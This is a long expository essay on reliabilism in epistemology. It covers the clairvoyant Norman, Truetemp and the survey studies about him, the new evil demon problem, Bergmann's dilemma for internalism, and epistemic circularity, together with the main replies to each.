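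Goldman also held that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led him not to hold it. This condition rules out the beliefs of Samantha, Casper and Maud, who could each have reasoned from the evidence, but not Norman's, since he has no such evidence. BonJour thinks it also rules out some beliefs that it shouldn't. In his example, a historian named Cecil answers a question correctly by ordinary research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly but would have given the wrong answer this time. It is hard to see why his belief should lose its justification because he didn't look into the ball.

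In 1992 Goldman proposed a different theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls approved-list reliabilism. It describes how people decide whether to call a belief justified. From experience, they form opinions about which processes are reliable in the actual world, and build up mental lists of good and bad ones. When they hear about a particular belief, they compare its source with these lists. Norman's power sounds like extra-sensory perception, which is on most people's bad list, so they call his belief unjustified even though the power is perfectly reliable in the story.

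This plausibly explains why readers react as they do, and it fits Zalabardo's suspicion that they can't set aside their disbelief in clairvoyance. But it leaves open whether Norman's belief *is* unjustified. Someone could answer that "Norman is justified" is true whenever his process is on the speaker's good list. Then people in a society that had tested clairvoyants and come to trust them could truly say that Norman's belief was justified, while we could truly say that the same belief was unjustified. Justification would depend on what the speaker had learned about a process as well as on how reliable the process was.

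Lyons adds the condition that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a *primal system*. Such a system developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and the person cannot follow its workings by introspection as a train of reasoning. Eyesight is the standard example. Lyons thinks that readers picture Norman as having acquired his power recently, for example from radioactive waste or as a surgeon's prank. A power like that is not a primal system, and neither is Truetemp's device. The woman in the hatchery seems to meet the condition, because her skill developed from ordinary vision and long practice.

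However, we can change the story so that Norman was born with the beginnings of his power and it matured through childhood as his eyesight did. As long as he has still never had occasion to notice it, things seem no different to him and BonJour would make the same complaint, but Lyons's condition should now count the belief as justified. The condition may also exclude too much. Suppose a surgeon gives a blind woman an artificial eye that works perfectly from the moment she wakes up. If Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified because his device did not develop in the right way, her first visual beliefs seem to be unjustified too.

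Virtue reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa and John Greco require a belief to come from a reliable ability and to show some intellectual virtue in the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this second requirement seems to bring in the subjective factors that internalists care about. It is hard to decide how many of these factors to include. If virtue requires only that the ability be a settled part of the person, a Norman who has had his power for years will qualify. If it requires him to have some idea that the ability is a good one, he will not qualify, but neither will small children, whom reliabilists wanted to count as having knowledge. A virtue reliabilist who excludes Norman on the second ground has accepted much of BonJour's demand.

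### The guest who could not say how she knew

Amia Srinivasan rejects step 4. In her 2020 example, a young British woman of Arab descent called Nour has dinner at the home of a university friend. The friend's father is polite and generous, and everyone talks amiably. Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She goes back over the evening and can't find anything he did that would support this. If pressed, she would say that she "just knows". The father is in fact racist, and Nour unconsciously registered subtle cues he gave off.

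Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief that her host is racist is justified and counts as knowledge. Many readers who were ready to criticise Norman will agree with Srinivasan about Nour. Nour's case shows, at least, that it is not always irresponsible to hold a belief one can't defend. Telling Nour to drop her belief until she can cite a remark or a gesture seems like bad advice.

But Nour's belief, unlike Norman's, is a response to what she saw and heard during an evening with the man. A mentalist such as Feldman or Conee could try to count the cues she registered as part of her mental life, and so as evidence she has. Readers may also assume that Nour has met racists before and has learned that her sense of them is usually right. Suppose instead that this is the first such conviction she has ever had, and that she has no idea whether feelings of this kind are reliable. She then looks more like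 Norman, and it is less obvious how to judge her case. So the example is strong evidence against requiring access to grounds, but weaker evidence against requiring access to reliability, since it isn't clear that Nour lacks that access.

Accepting Srinivasan's verdict on purely reliabilist grounds also has a drawback. Another guest might leave another dinner with an equally strong conviction about her host because she has a habit of suspicion that is usually wrong. Her belief would be unjustified, and she might be unable to tell her situation from Nour's.

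### What people say about Truetemp

Philosophers have also surveyed other people about these cases. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) argued that much of epistemology would face a serious problem if intuitions about knowledge varied in certain ways, and that there was already substantial evidence that some do. They gave undergraduates at Rutgers University three versions of Truetemp. In the first, a falling rock gives one man his ability to tell the temperature. In another, well-meaning scientists sent by the elders give him the ability, and in the third the change affects a whole community. East Asian students were more willing to say that the person "really knows" as the change became more socially approved. Later attempts to reproduce the cultural differences the paper reported have failed, with one exception, which concerns a different case.

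In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested whether the order in which people read the cases affects their judgments. They surveyed 228 undergraduates about a man called Charles, whose brain a falling rock has "rewired" so that he is always right about the temperature. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. Some had first read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas. Others had first read about a man who has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Students who had read about the professor agreed less that Charles knows the temperature than those who had read about the coin. Jennifer Wright found a similar pattern in 2010 with yes-or-no answers.

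Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, reports three failed attempts to replicate the 2008 effect, one in Polish and two in English, though he does not regard them as decisive. Philosophers later ran three larger online experiments, with 1,626, 740 and 555 people, and excluded anyone who had studied philosophy at university. In the table, the first figure in each row is for people who read Truetemp with no other case before it.

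| | Truetemp alone | After clear knowledge | After clear non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues (average, 1 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Larger repeat | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first experiment (share saying he knows) | not reported | 40% | 55% |
| Larger repeat | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment (share saying he knows) | not reported | 57% | 84% |
| Larger repeat | 61% | 65% | 68% |

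Reading about a clear case of knowledge first made almost no difference in any of the three repeats. Reading about a clear case of non-knowledge first made a large difference in only one, where it raised the share who attributed knowledge to Truetemp from 39 to 57 per cent. The researchers suspected that this result was a false positive. The evidence that judgments about Truetemp depend on the order of presentation is now weak.

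The first column matters more for the dispute about reliabilism. The last experiment used nearly the same words as Lehrer, who had offered the case as one in which the man plainly does *not* know. Yet 61 per cent of the people who read only that story said that Charles knew the temperature. With the falling rock, only 39 per cent said that he knew, but when other people rated their agreement with that claim about the same story, the average was above the midpoint of the scale. So the answers seem to depend somewhat on the details of the story and on how the researchers ask the question.

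A defender of Lehrer can find fault with the 61 per cent. His wording includes the statement that the device is a reliable way of forming beliefs, which may have nudged people towards "yes". Some of them may also have meant only that Charles had the right answer. On the other hand, the first of the large experiments counted only people who correctly recalled that Charles was always right, so they had at least taken in the stipulation. (Whether they could really picture such a man is another matter, as it is with Norman.)

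Knobe (2021) argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups and situations. Machery and Stich reply, in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, that he relied on a selective sample of the research and that intuitions vary significantly between groups. But even if Knobe is right, intuitions can be stable without being shared. About 60 percent of people who read Lehrer's story on its own disagreed with him. A philosopher therefore can't refute reliabilism by reporting that Truetemp obviously doesn't know. She needs an argument for that verdict, and the surveys don't affect BonJour's argument about responsibility.

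### What would satisfy the critic

Suppose that Norman starts to keep a diary. Over a year he writes down 300 beliefs about where various officials are, checks them against the newspapers, and finds that all 300 were right. He still has no idea how he does it, since the beliefs come to him without any image or feeling. But it would now be strange to call him irresponsible for accepting the next one, and if he had to bet, he could sensibly bet on it. What he has gained is access to reliability. (He had to trust his memory and the newspapers to get it, and a stubborn critic might ask what entitles him to do that.)

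Now suppose the diary shows that 294 of Norman's beliefs were right and 6 were wrong, and that the 6 felt exactly like the others. He is then in the same position as the woman in the hatchery once she has seen her results. He still seems entitled to his next belief, provided he doesn't treat it as certain. If he reflects critically on that belief, as he has a duty to, he will conclude that it is very probably true, and BonJour's argument doesn't require him to do more.

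The original cases could hardly have shown that a knower must be able to detect his own errors. BonJour made Norman completely reliable in the circumstances, and Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature are correct, so neither man has a mistake to catch. Norman's power does depend on conditions that only "usually obtain", so it may sometimes fail without his noticing, but BonJour makes no use of this. If his argument works, it supports a demand for access to reliability, which is weaker than a demand for error detection because one good record can meet it for every belief of the same kind. A critic who thinks that the woman in the hatchery lacks knowledge because her 20 mistakes an hour feel like all her other judgments will need a different argument.

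## The new evil demon and blameless belief from unreliable processes

Norman is reliable but has no reason to think so. Critics of reliabilism also use the opposite case, in which someone has every reason to trust her senses and they are always wrong. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, asked readers to imagine that, unknown to us, a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. Our experiences would be just as they are now. Reliabilism implies that our beliefs would then be unjustified, and Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable. (A note to the paper credits the criticism to Stewart Cohen.)

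Later versions usually compare two people. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, calls them Norma and Vicki. Norma is an ordinary woman walking around a park. Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients, and a computer gives her experiences exactly like Norma's. When Norma sees an oak, Vicki believes that she sees one too, but there is no oak near her. Vicki doesn't know that the computer is deceiving her and has no way to find out.

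Descartes used a demon to ask how anyone can know that the world is as it seems. The new problem assumes that Norma does know about the park, and asks how Vicki compares with her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps, which come to this:

1. Vicki is no less justified in her beliefs than Norma is in hers.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
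3. So, since Norma's beliefs are justified, a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The argument challenges the claim that reliability is *necessary* for justification, whereas Norman's case challenged the claim that it is sufficient, so a reliabilist who has answered Norman's case still has to answer Vicki's. The argument does not suggest that Vicki knows anything about her surroundings, and Lehrer and Cohen agree that she doesn't, because her beliefs about them are false. A philosopher such as Kornblith, who does not make justification a condition of knowledge, can therefore accept all three steps of the argument and still hold that knowledge requires reliability.

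Some internalists, including John Pollock and Joseph Cruz in 1999, have drawn the larger conclusion that reliability has nothing to do with justification. The argument shows at most that a process need not be reliable in the believer's own surroundings, so justification might still require it to be reliable somewhere else.

Lehrer and Cohen support the first step by saying that to call a belief justified is to judge how well the believer has pursued the truth, and Vicki has pursued it as well as Norma. Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*, added that someone whose belief fits the available evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". That is surely right about responsibility, but most of the replies are about whether it is also right about justification.

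### Normal worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In 1986 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified only if the process behind it is reliable in *normal* worlds, which are those where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe that eyesight is a good guide to what is nearby, so eyesight is reliable in normal worlds, and Vicki's beliefs can be justified. The proposal also handles Lehrer and Cohen's original case, in which we ourselves are the demon's victims. Our beliefs could still be justified, because which worlds count as normal depends on what we believe about our world, even if we are mistaken.

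Goldman abandoned the proposal two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In the example, people detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves, as we do by light. Under the proposal their beliefs would be unjustified, because clairvoyance does not work in normal worlds, even though they find their way about as well as we do. Graham adds that our general beliefs about the world probably contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. If so, they cannot all be true in any possible world, and there are no normal worlds in which to test whether a process is reliable.

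### Strong and weak justification

In the 1988 paper where he gave up normal worlds, Goldman argued that people use "justified" in two senses. G. J. Mattey's lecture notes on the paper describe Goldman's example of a man in a pre-scientific culture who makes a prediction using a method his society approves of, such as astrology. The man's belief seems unjustified because astrology is a bad method, but it also seems justified because he could not be expected to see what is wrong with it.

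A belief is *strongly* justified, on Goldman's account, only if it comes from a process that is reliable in the believer's world. It is *weakly* justified if it comes from an unreliable process but the believer is blameless. Goldman gave these conditions for being blameless:

- The believer does not think the process is unreliable.
- She has no reliable way of telling that it is.
- No other process that she trusts would lead her to think so if she used it.

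Vicki meets all of these conditions, so her beliefs are weakly justified, while Norma's are strongly justified. Under the second condition, Vicki's beliefs are weakly justified partly because she cannot discover the fault in her senses. If she could have discovered it but hadn't tried, they would not be weakly justified.

BonJour objected that this does not capture the original judgment that Vicki is *at least as* justified as Norma. Goldman gives Norma one kind of justification and Vicki another. Sosa (1991), in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, points out that nobody can have both kinds for the same belief, since one requires a reliable process and the other an unreliable one. So the two women can't have weak justification in common.

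Dropping the requirement of unreliability easily repairs the definition. A belief is then weakly justified whenever the believer is blameless. Norma's and Vicki's beliefs both qualify, but so do those of too many other people. Suppose that captors brainwash a man into believing that there is an oak in a certain park. He is blameless too, because he cannot find out what they did to him, and he has no memory or impression of having seen the oak. Robert Audi objects that a deceived person like Vicki has more to support her belief than someone like this man does, since it looks to her as if there is an oak in front of her.

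In a more extreme example from Sosa, demons throw dice to decide what a man will believe and happen to give him a perfectly coherent set of beliefs, including beliefs about how reliable his faculties are. But the beliefs have nothing to do with his experience. He believes that he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that there is a black cube of coal before him when it looks to him like a round white snowball. He does not think that his beliefs come from an unreliable source, and he has no way of discovering that they do. Something is still wrong with him that is not wrong with Vicki, so an explanation of why she is as justified as Norma must appeal to more than her blamelessness and the coherence of her beliefs.

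Internalists can say that Vicki's beliefs fit her experience. Reliabilists need to explain why that fit is a merit, preferably in terms of reliability.

### Borrowing reliability from our own world

Sosa's explanation is that Vicki forms beliefs in a way that would usually lead to the truth in our environment, although it doesn't in hers. In later work he called a belief *apt-justified* if it comes from an ability that is reliable in the believer's world, and *adroit-justified* if it comes from one that is reliable in our actual world. Norma's beliefs are both, Vicki's are only adroit-justified, and the brainwashed man's are neither. (From 2007 Sosa used the words differently. A belief is now adroit if it comes from a reliable skill, and apt if it is true because of that skill, as an archer's shot may hit the target because she shoots well.)

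Goldman objected that ordinary people do not judge beliefs relative to two sets of circumstances in this way. Graham objects instead that "our actual world" refers to whichever world the speaker is in. If we say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, we speak truly, but if Vicki says so herself, she speaks falsely, because her eyesight is not reliable in *her* actual world. If she has done nothing wrong, it is hard to see why we can truly call her beliefs justified and she cannot. The same difficulty arises if we are in the vat ourselves. Unlike the theory of normal worlds, Sosa's account would then give our beliefs about our surroundings neither sort of justification.

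Juan Comesaña tried to explain the shift as an ordinary feature of language. On his *indexical reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it is "actually reliable". The word "actually" can refer to the speaker's world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's location, but sometimes it adds nothing. So "Vicki's beliefs are justified" can mean that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world, which is true, or that it is reliable in hers, which is false. Comesaña thinks the demon argument seems to refute reliabilism only because it switches from one reading to the other.

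In *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that the second reading isn't available. Comesaña took his two readings from Robert Stalnaker's theory of meaning. For the first, we fix what the sentence means when we say it here and ask whether that is true in each possible world. For the second, we ask whether the sentence would be true in each world if someone said it in that world. On the second reading, the sentence would be false in Vicki's world but is true in ours, because it is true when said here. Both readings are therefore true in our world, but Comesaña needed one of them to be false.

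This seems to defeat Comesaña's claim to have found the two readings without treating "justified" as ambiguous. It is much less of a problem for Sosa, who openly distinguished two sorts of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the basic strategy of appealing to two types of reliability remains popular.

### Where the believer's abilities came from

Other reliabilists judge a process by how reliable it is in surroundings from the believer's own past, so that the verdict does not depend on who is speaking. In 2005 Majors and Sawyer proposed *home-world reliabilism*, which starts from the idea that what people can think about depends partly on what they have dealt with. If a community used the word "gold" for a similar-looking metal, someone raised there who said "that is gold" would express a different belief from ours. A person's home world consists of the environments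 that give her thoughts their content in this way, and her belief is justified only if the process behind it is reliable there. A woman who had spent her whole life in a vat would never have dealt with trees, so she could not have Norma's thoughts about oaks and would not be Norma's mental twin.

Comesaña had already pointed out in 2002 that this idea about thought may not remove the problem by itself. Suppose that a woman lives normally until the demon begins to deceive her the day after her thirtieth birthday. She can certainly think about oaks. Home-world reliabilists can say that her new beliefs are justified, because the demon has in effect moved her out of her home world. But then she could correctly think that her new beliefs are justified and wrongly infer that they come from a reliable process. The lifelong victim is a problem too, because she presumably believes something, and the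 theory makes all her beliefs unjustified unless she is reliably right about some subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty that doesn't involve a demon. If philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured, ordinary beliefs about colours would turn out never to have been justified, although the people who held them could hardly have known.

Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham appeal to normal *conditions* for using a process. Leplin counts a process as reliable if it would never produce or sustain false beliefs in normal conditions. Graham uses biological functions to explain which conditions are normal. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they exist today partly as a result of having pumped blood in the past. Graham thinks human perception similarly has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, and that normal conditions are those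 in which it acquired that function. Vicki's perceptual system is working properly in the wrong conditions, like a car that runs perfectly on a garage lift but can't go anywhere.

Graham therefore distinguishes grades of what he calls warrant. A perceptual belief has the first grade if it comes from a perceptual system that has this function and is working normally, and the second if the believer is also in normal conditions. Vicki's beliefs have only the first grade, while Norma's have both. This partly answers BonJour's complaint, because Norma and Vicki share a grade of warrant that the brainwashed man lacks. But Norma still has more warrant than Vicki, so the answer will not satisfy a critic who thinks they are equally justified in every respect.

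The difficulty Graham takes most seriously is why reliability in one place should justify a belief in another. He points out that Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in New Jersey. He answers that past success defines what it is for a perceptual system to work normally, so when Vicki's system works normally, it meets a standard that is about getting things right. It isn't clear that this is enough, because a banknote also owes its status to the economy that issued it, and that doesn't make it usable in New Jersey.

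Natural selection does not always favour accuracy. A rabbit's sense of danger may be wrong most of the time, because failing to notice a fox is more dangerous than running from nothing. A creature's senses could all be unreliable in this way, even in normal conditions, while its experiences were just like Norma's. Graham accepts that this creature's perceptual beliefs would have no warrant, and that ours would have none either if our world had always been a demon world. Internalists think that this creature, too, is as justified as Norma.

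Michael Bergmann (2004), in *Externalist justification without reliability*, concludes from the demon cases that justification does not require reliability, and he explains justification by proper function alone. He is still an externalist, and he has conceded that only some of a demon's possible victims have justified beliefs.

### Denying that the victim is justified

The remaining option is to reject the first step of the argument. Sosa called this the heroic response. Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor both take it, although Lyons grants that Vicki is rational. He also points out that her reasoning is still conditionally reliable, even though it starts from false beliefs.

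Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn go further and hold that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. On their view, Vicki's beliefs about her surroundings are blameless but unjustified, and the internalists who call them justified have confused blamelessness with justification. If Vicki has only an excuse, as Austin's distinction allows, Cohen can be right that justification is a matter of what people ought to believe but wrong to infer that it depends only on what they could have known.

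A drawback of this view is that it makes many ordinary beliefs unjustified as well. The eighteenth-century physicist who accepted Newton's theory had only an excuse, and so does the person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so Norma has evidence about the oak that Vicki lacks. Nicholas Silins objects that Norma should then be more confident than Vicki, although nothing in their experience could prompt either of them to adjust her confidence.

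Those who deny that Vicki is justified still need to distinguish her from the brainwashed man, since both are blameless. Littlejohn suggests in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we should excuse competent adults for a mistaken belief only if they reached it rationally. Vicki meets this condition but the brainwashed man does not, and perhaps he is more like an infant, to whom the usual standards do not apply. That is a reasonable distinction, but an excuse that depends on having responded rationally to experience is very close to what many internalists mean by "justification". The two sides may therefore be disagreeing mainly about which status to call "justification".

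Kent Bach proposed a compromise in which Vicki is justified in believing that there is an oak, but her belief is not justified. The first judgment is about how well she has done as a believer, and the second is about the belief and how it arose. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel replied that if a person is justified in believing something, it follows that her belief is justified.

### The verdicts compared

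The table shows whether each condition counts the belief about the oak as justified. Most of these philosophers did not discuss the brainwashed man as described here, so the last column applies their definitions to him, assuming that brainwashing is unreliable everywhere.

| Condition for justification | Norma | Vicki | Brainwashed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable in the believer's own world (strong or apt justification) | Yes | No | No |
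| Reliable in normal worlds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak justification, as Goldman defined it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blamelessness alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable in the speaker's world (adroit justification, Comesaña's first reading) | Yes | Yes, if we are speaking | No |
| Reliable in the believer's home world | Yes | Yes, if the deception began late enough | No |
| Normal functioning | Yes | Yes, if her senses have the right history | No |
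| Normal functioning in normal conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | No, but excused | No |
| Fits the believer's experience and other mental states (Feldman and Conee) | Yes | Yes | No |

Reliabilism has trouble with the judgments that Norma and Vicki are justified and the brainwashed man is not. Five of the rows match these judgments, though three do so only with a proviso about Vicki. None of the five includes a condition about noticing one's own mistakes.

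### What Vicki cannot detect

Vicki is wrong about everything she seems to see, and she never finds out. Cohen and those who agree with him call her justified anyway, so they can't also hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can tell when beliefs of that kind are wrong. The case therefore counts against requiring error detection as well as against requiring reliability.

A small change to the story shows why. Suppose Norma makes 1,000 judgments in the park and gets 20 wrong. She feels unsure about 50, including 15 of the 20 mistakes. She doubts 75 per cent of her errors and fewer than 4 per cent of her correct judgments, so her doubts are a good guide to her errors. Now suppose Vicki's demon tosses a coin before each of her judgments to decide whether it will be true. About 500 will be wrong. Because Vicki is Norma's twin, she feels unsure about the same 50, and about 25 of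 those will be wrong. She doubts about 5 per cent of her errors and about 5 per cent of her correct judgments, so her doubts don't help her tell which judgments are wrong.

Norma and Vicki have exactly the same doubts, but only Norma's doubts pick out her mistakes. Error detection is therefore external, as reliability is. An internalist who believes that people who are alike from the inside have the same justification cannot make error detection a condition of justification. She can ask people to be less sure when their evidence is poor, such as when they have only glimpsed something. But Vicki does this as well as Norma does, and still catches no more of her mistakes than she would by chance.

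The other two demands fit the demon argument better. Vicki has access to her grounds, because she can say that she believes there is an oak because of how it looks. Whether she has access to her reliability depends on what such access requires. Lehrer and Cohen require only that a person's reliability about such things be probable given everything she accepts. Vicki accepts whatever Norma accepts, so she meets this condition, although what she accepts about her own reliability is false. If an internalist demands instead that the person *know* that her senses are reliable, Vicki fails, and the internalist can no longer call her justified. An internalist can therefore consistently use the demon argument and demand access to reliability only if she accepts misleading reasons. She is then not demanding access to one's faults, since Vicki meets her demand with no idea that anything is wrong.

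A critic could still require error detection for knowledge. Lehrer and Cohen come close to this in the same paper. They consider someone who cannot evaluate how reliable his perceptual beliefs are or "estimate when they are probably in error and when not". With luck he may have many true beliefs and very few false ones, but they say he has only information, not knowledge. They would prefer to say the same of small children and animals, though they are willing to allow them a primitive kind of knowledge. They think most adults can evaluate simple perceptions and memories fairly well, which is why it makes sense to ask people how sure they are of what they saw.

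This is consistent with calling Vicki justified, since nobody thinks she knows there is an oak. But her case does not support the requirement, because her belief is false, which is enough to explain why she doesn't know. Lehrer and Cohen say they are relying on a basic intuition here and do not expect everyone to share it. They add a psychological account, on which perception produces beliefs automatically and a second system, with access to background information, determines whether the person accepts them. That explains how people might be able to evaluate their beliefs, but not why they must be able to do so to know anything.

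The requirement matters more for the woman in the hatchery, whose beliefs are nearly all true. If she only has to be able to estimate her chance of being wrong, she can do that once she has seen her results, and it is 2 per cent for every chick. If she has to be able to tell which of her judgments are more likely than others to be mistaken, she can't, and Lehrer and Cohen would have to say that she doesn't know the sex of any of the chicks.

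## Whether a believer can check her own reliability

Lehrer and Cohen want a knower to be able to evaluate her own reliability, and BonJour wants her to have a reason to trust the process behind her belief. Either way, she has to rely on something while evaluating it. When the clairvoyant Norman tested his power with a diary, he relied on his memory and on the newspapers. If he needed a reason to trust his clairvoyance, he would seem to need a reason to trust his memory too, and then a reason to trust whatever he used to check it.

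Zalabardo sets out this ancient worry as an argument with three premises:

- A belief is knowledge only if the believer has adequate evidence for it.
- Adequate evidence consists of other beliefs that meet the same standard and that, in her view, make the first one likely.
- Evidence that goes round in a circle does not count.

Since nobody has infinitely many beliefs, the premises imply that nobody knows anything. Anyone who thinks that people know things must reject a premise, and BonJour has rejected two at different times. In the 1980s he allowed circles, because he thought that beliefs could support one another. He later decided that this view faced fatal objections, and held instead that some evidence does not consist of further beliefs. He never gave up the first premise, which reliabilists reject. On their view, a belief that comes from good eyesight can end the chain, whether or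 not the believer has any evidence that her eyes are good.

### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann argued in a 2006 book that internalists have no way out. Hasan (2011), in *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism*, gives the argument in full. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Internalists say that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware of something that contributes to its justification, or could become aware of it by reflecting.
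2. This awareness either includes seeing the thing as relevant to whether the belief is true or justified (*strong* awareness), or it does not (*weak* awareness).
3. If internalists require strong awareness, they face an endless regress, and no belief is justified.
4. If they require only weak awareness, a belief can meet the requirement and still be true by accident from the believer's point of view. That was the complaint about Norman, and it was the main reason for requiring awareness at all.
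5. So we should not be internalists.

To see how the regress in step 3 starts, suppose Norma believes there is an oak in front of her because of how it looks. Strong awareness requires her to judge that this look is a good sign of an oak. That judgment needs justification too, since a baseless one would not help her. So she must be aware of something that supports it, perhaps her past success at identifying trees, and judge that this success is relevant to whether the look is a good sign of an oak. This further judgment also needs justification, and each new one is more complicated than the last. Requiring only that she be *able* to make these judgments makes little difference, because she would still need to be capable of thoughts of unlimited complexity.

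Some internalists are willing to accept that we may have no good reasons for our beliefs about the external world. But this regress would also prevent anyone from being justified in believing that she has a headache.

For step 4, Bergmann imagines that Jack correctly believes there is a large white ball before him. Jack is aware of his visual experience but does not think of it as having anything to do with whether there is a ball. Bergmann says that, by the internalists' own standard, it is still an accident from Jack's point of view that his belief is true.

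Mentalists such as Feldman and Conee do not require awareness, so the dilemma does not directly apply to them. Bergmann replies that a theory without this requirement can't account for the intuitions that make people internalists. That is a fair objection to a mentalist who relies on Norman's case, though she may have other reasons for her view.

### Acquaintance and seemings

Many internalists reply by looking for a kind of weak awareness that does better than Jack's. Fumerton, in *Justification Without Awareness*, a review of Bergmann's book, appeals to *direct acquaintance*, in which a fact is simply present to the mind. For example, someone who thinks she has a headache may be acquainted with both the headache and the match between it and her thought. Acquaintance is not a judgment, so it needs no justification of its own and the regress does not start. Fumerton thinks a person in this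 position feels no need for further knowledge about her knowledge.

Bergmann objects that a person could be acquainted with the match between his belief and his experience without having any idea that they match. The person might think that his experience of red is no more relevant to his belief that he is having it than the mild pain in his left knee is. Hasan answers that if someone is already acquainted with everything that makes a thought true, it is excessive to require a judgment about it as well.

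Hasan's answer is plausible for headaches but helps much less with beliefs about oaks and chicks, since nobody is acquainted in this way with the sex of a chick. Fumerton also considers allowing that acquaintance with a similar fact could justify a false belief. He grants that the good and bad cases would then feel the same to the believer, but insists that they are very different.

McAllister's *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* offers a reply that covers more beliefs. A *seeming* is an experience that presents something as true, as when it seems to Norma that there is an oak ahead. According to *phenomenal conservatism*, which Michael Huemer made prominent in 2001, a seeming is evidence for what it presents, and we should trust it unless we have a reason for doubt. McAllister argues that if something seems true to a person and she has no reason to doubt it, its truth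 is not an accident from her point of view. She doesn't need to judge that the seeming is relevant, because she is already aware of its relevance in having it.

*Bergmann's dilemma* (Rogers and Matheson, 2011) also appealed to seemings, but described them as inclinations to believe. McAllister replies that merely feeling inclined to believe something does not obviously count in favour of its truth.

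BonJour's Norman has only a bare belief about the President, so McAllister can say that he lacks a seeming. But suppose it vividly seems to Norman that the President is in New York. Phenomenal conservatism then implies that he has evidence for his belief, although he still has no idea whether such seemings are ever right. BonJour would probably still object. And in the hatchery, the woman's 20 mistakes an hour seem as true to her as her correct judgments, so she has equal evidence for all of them. McAllister avoids the regress by letting people trust their seemings before they have any evidence of reliability, which means giving up the demand for access to reliability.

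### Being justified and showing it

Alston thought that the demand often came from confusing defending a belief with being justified in holding it. If someone challenges the chick sexer, she can't defend her judgment without some reason to think that she is good at judging chicks. It doesn't follow that she needs this reason to be justified, since she may be justified whether or not she ever defends her judgment. In 1980 Alston called mistakes of this kind "level confusions", because they apply a requirement on beliefs *about* one's justification to the original belief.

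Confusing having a reason with stating it makes the regress look more threatening than it is. A stubborn questioner can always ask for another reason, and everyone eventually runs out of answers, but that doesn't show that the first belief was unjustified. However, the charge of confusing the two doesn't refute BonJour. Nobody is questioning Norman, and BonJour complains that Norman has no reason of his own to think his belief is true, not that Norman can't state one. BonJour may still be wrong to require such a reason.

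Ernest Sosa proposed that each side is right about one kind of knowledge. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, he says that *animal knowledge* requires only a belief that comes from a reliable ability. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the belief to fit into the person's wider view of things, including her view of how she came to believe it. An infant who recognises food has animal knowledge that it is there. An adult who understands something about food and about her own senses can have both kinds.

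An animal's belief may be just as true as a person's, but Sosa argues that reflective knowledge gives a person a wider view, which lets her explain what she senses, make predictions, and exercise more control, and presumably makes her more reliable too. Moore (1991), in *Reason Dethroned; Knowledge Regained*, argues that knowledge has benefits besides truth, such as being easy to pass on to others, and that knowledge as externalists describe it lacks them. The woman in the hatchery could hardly persuade a buyer to accept her judgment if neither of them knew anything about her record.

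How much more reliable she becomes depends on what her wider view contains. If she knows only that she is right about 98 per cent of chicks, she can decide how much to bet on the next one, but she will make as many mistakes as before. If the records also show that 15 of her 20 mistakes each hour involve a single breed, which makes up 100 of the 1,000 chicks, she can pass those 100 to a colleague. She will then make 5 mistakes among the other 900, which makes her right about 99.4 per cent of the chicks she keeps.

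Having more beliefs about one's beliefs is not enough. The victim of Sosa's dice-throwing demons could have a flawless account of his own faculties, an account of that account, and so on for many levels, and still be no better off. The woman's records are useful because somebody waited to see how the chicks turned out.

### Checking a petrol gauge against itself

If people can know things before they know that their faculties are reliable, they might use that knowledge to find out that their faculties are reliable. Alston described how this would work for perception. Someone collects a large number of perceptual beliefs, notes that they are true, and infers that perception is reliable. But he has to use perception to tell that they are true. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. The argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise, but anyone defending the premises would eventually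 have to appeal to the conclusion.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston accepted that an argument that relies on perception to show that perception is reliable could justify its conclusion, if perception is in fact reliable. He also thought it offered "a stone instead of bread", since a crystal-gazer could defend her crystal ball in the same way. Thomas Reid had compared this sort of test to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Fumerton concluded in 1995 that a theory must be false if it allows people to justify the reliability of perception by using perception.

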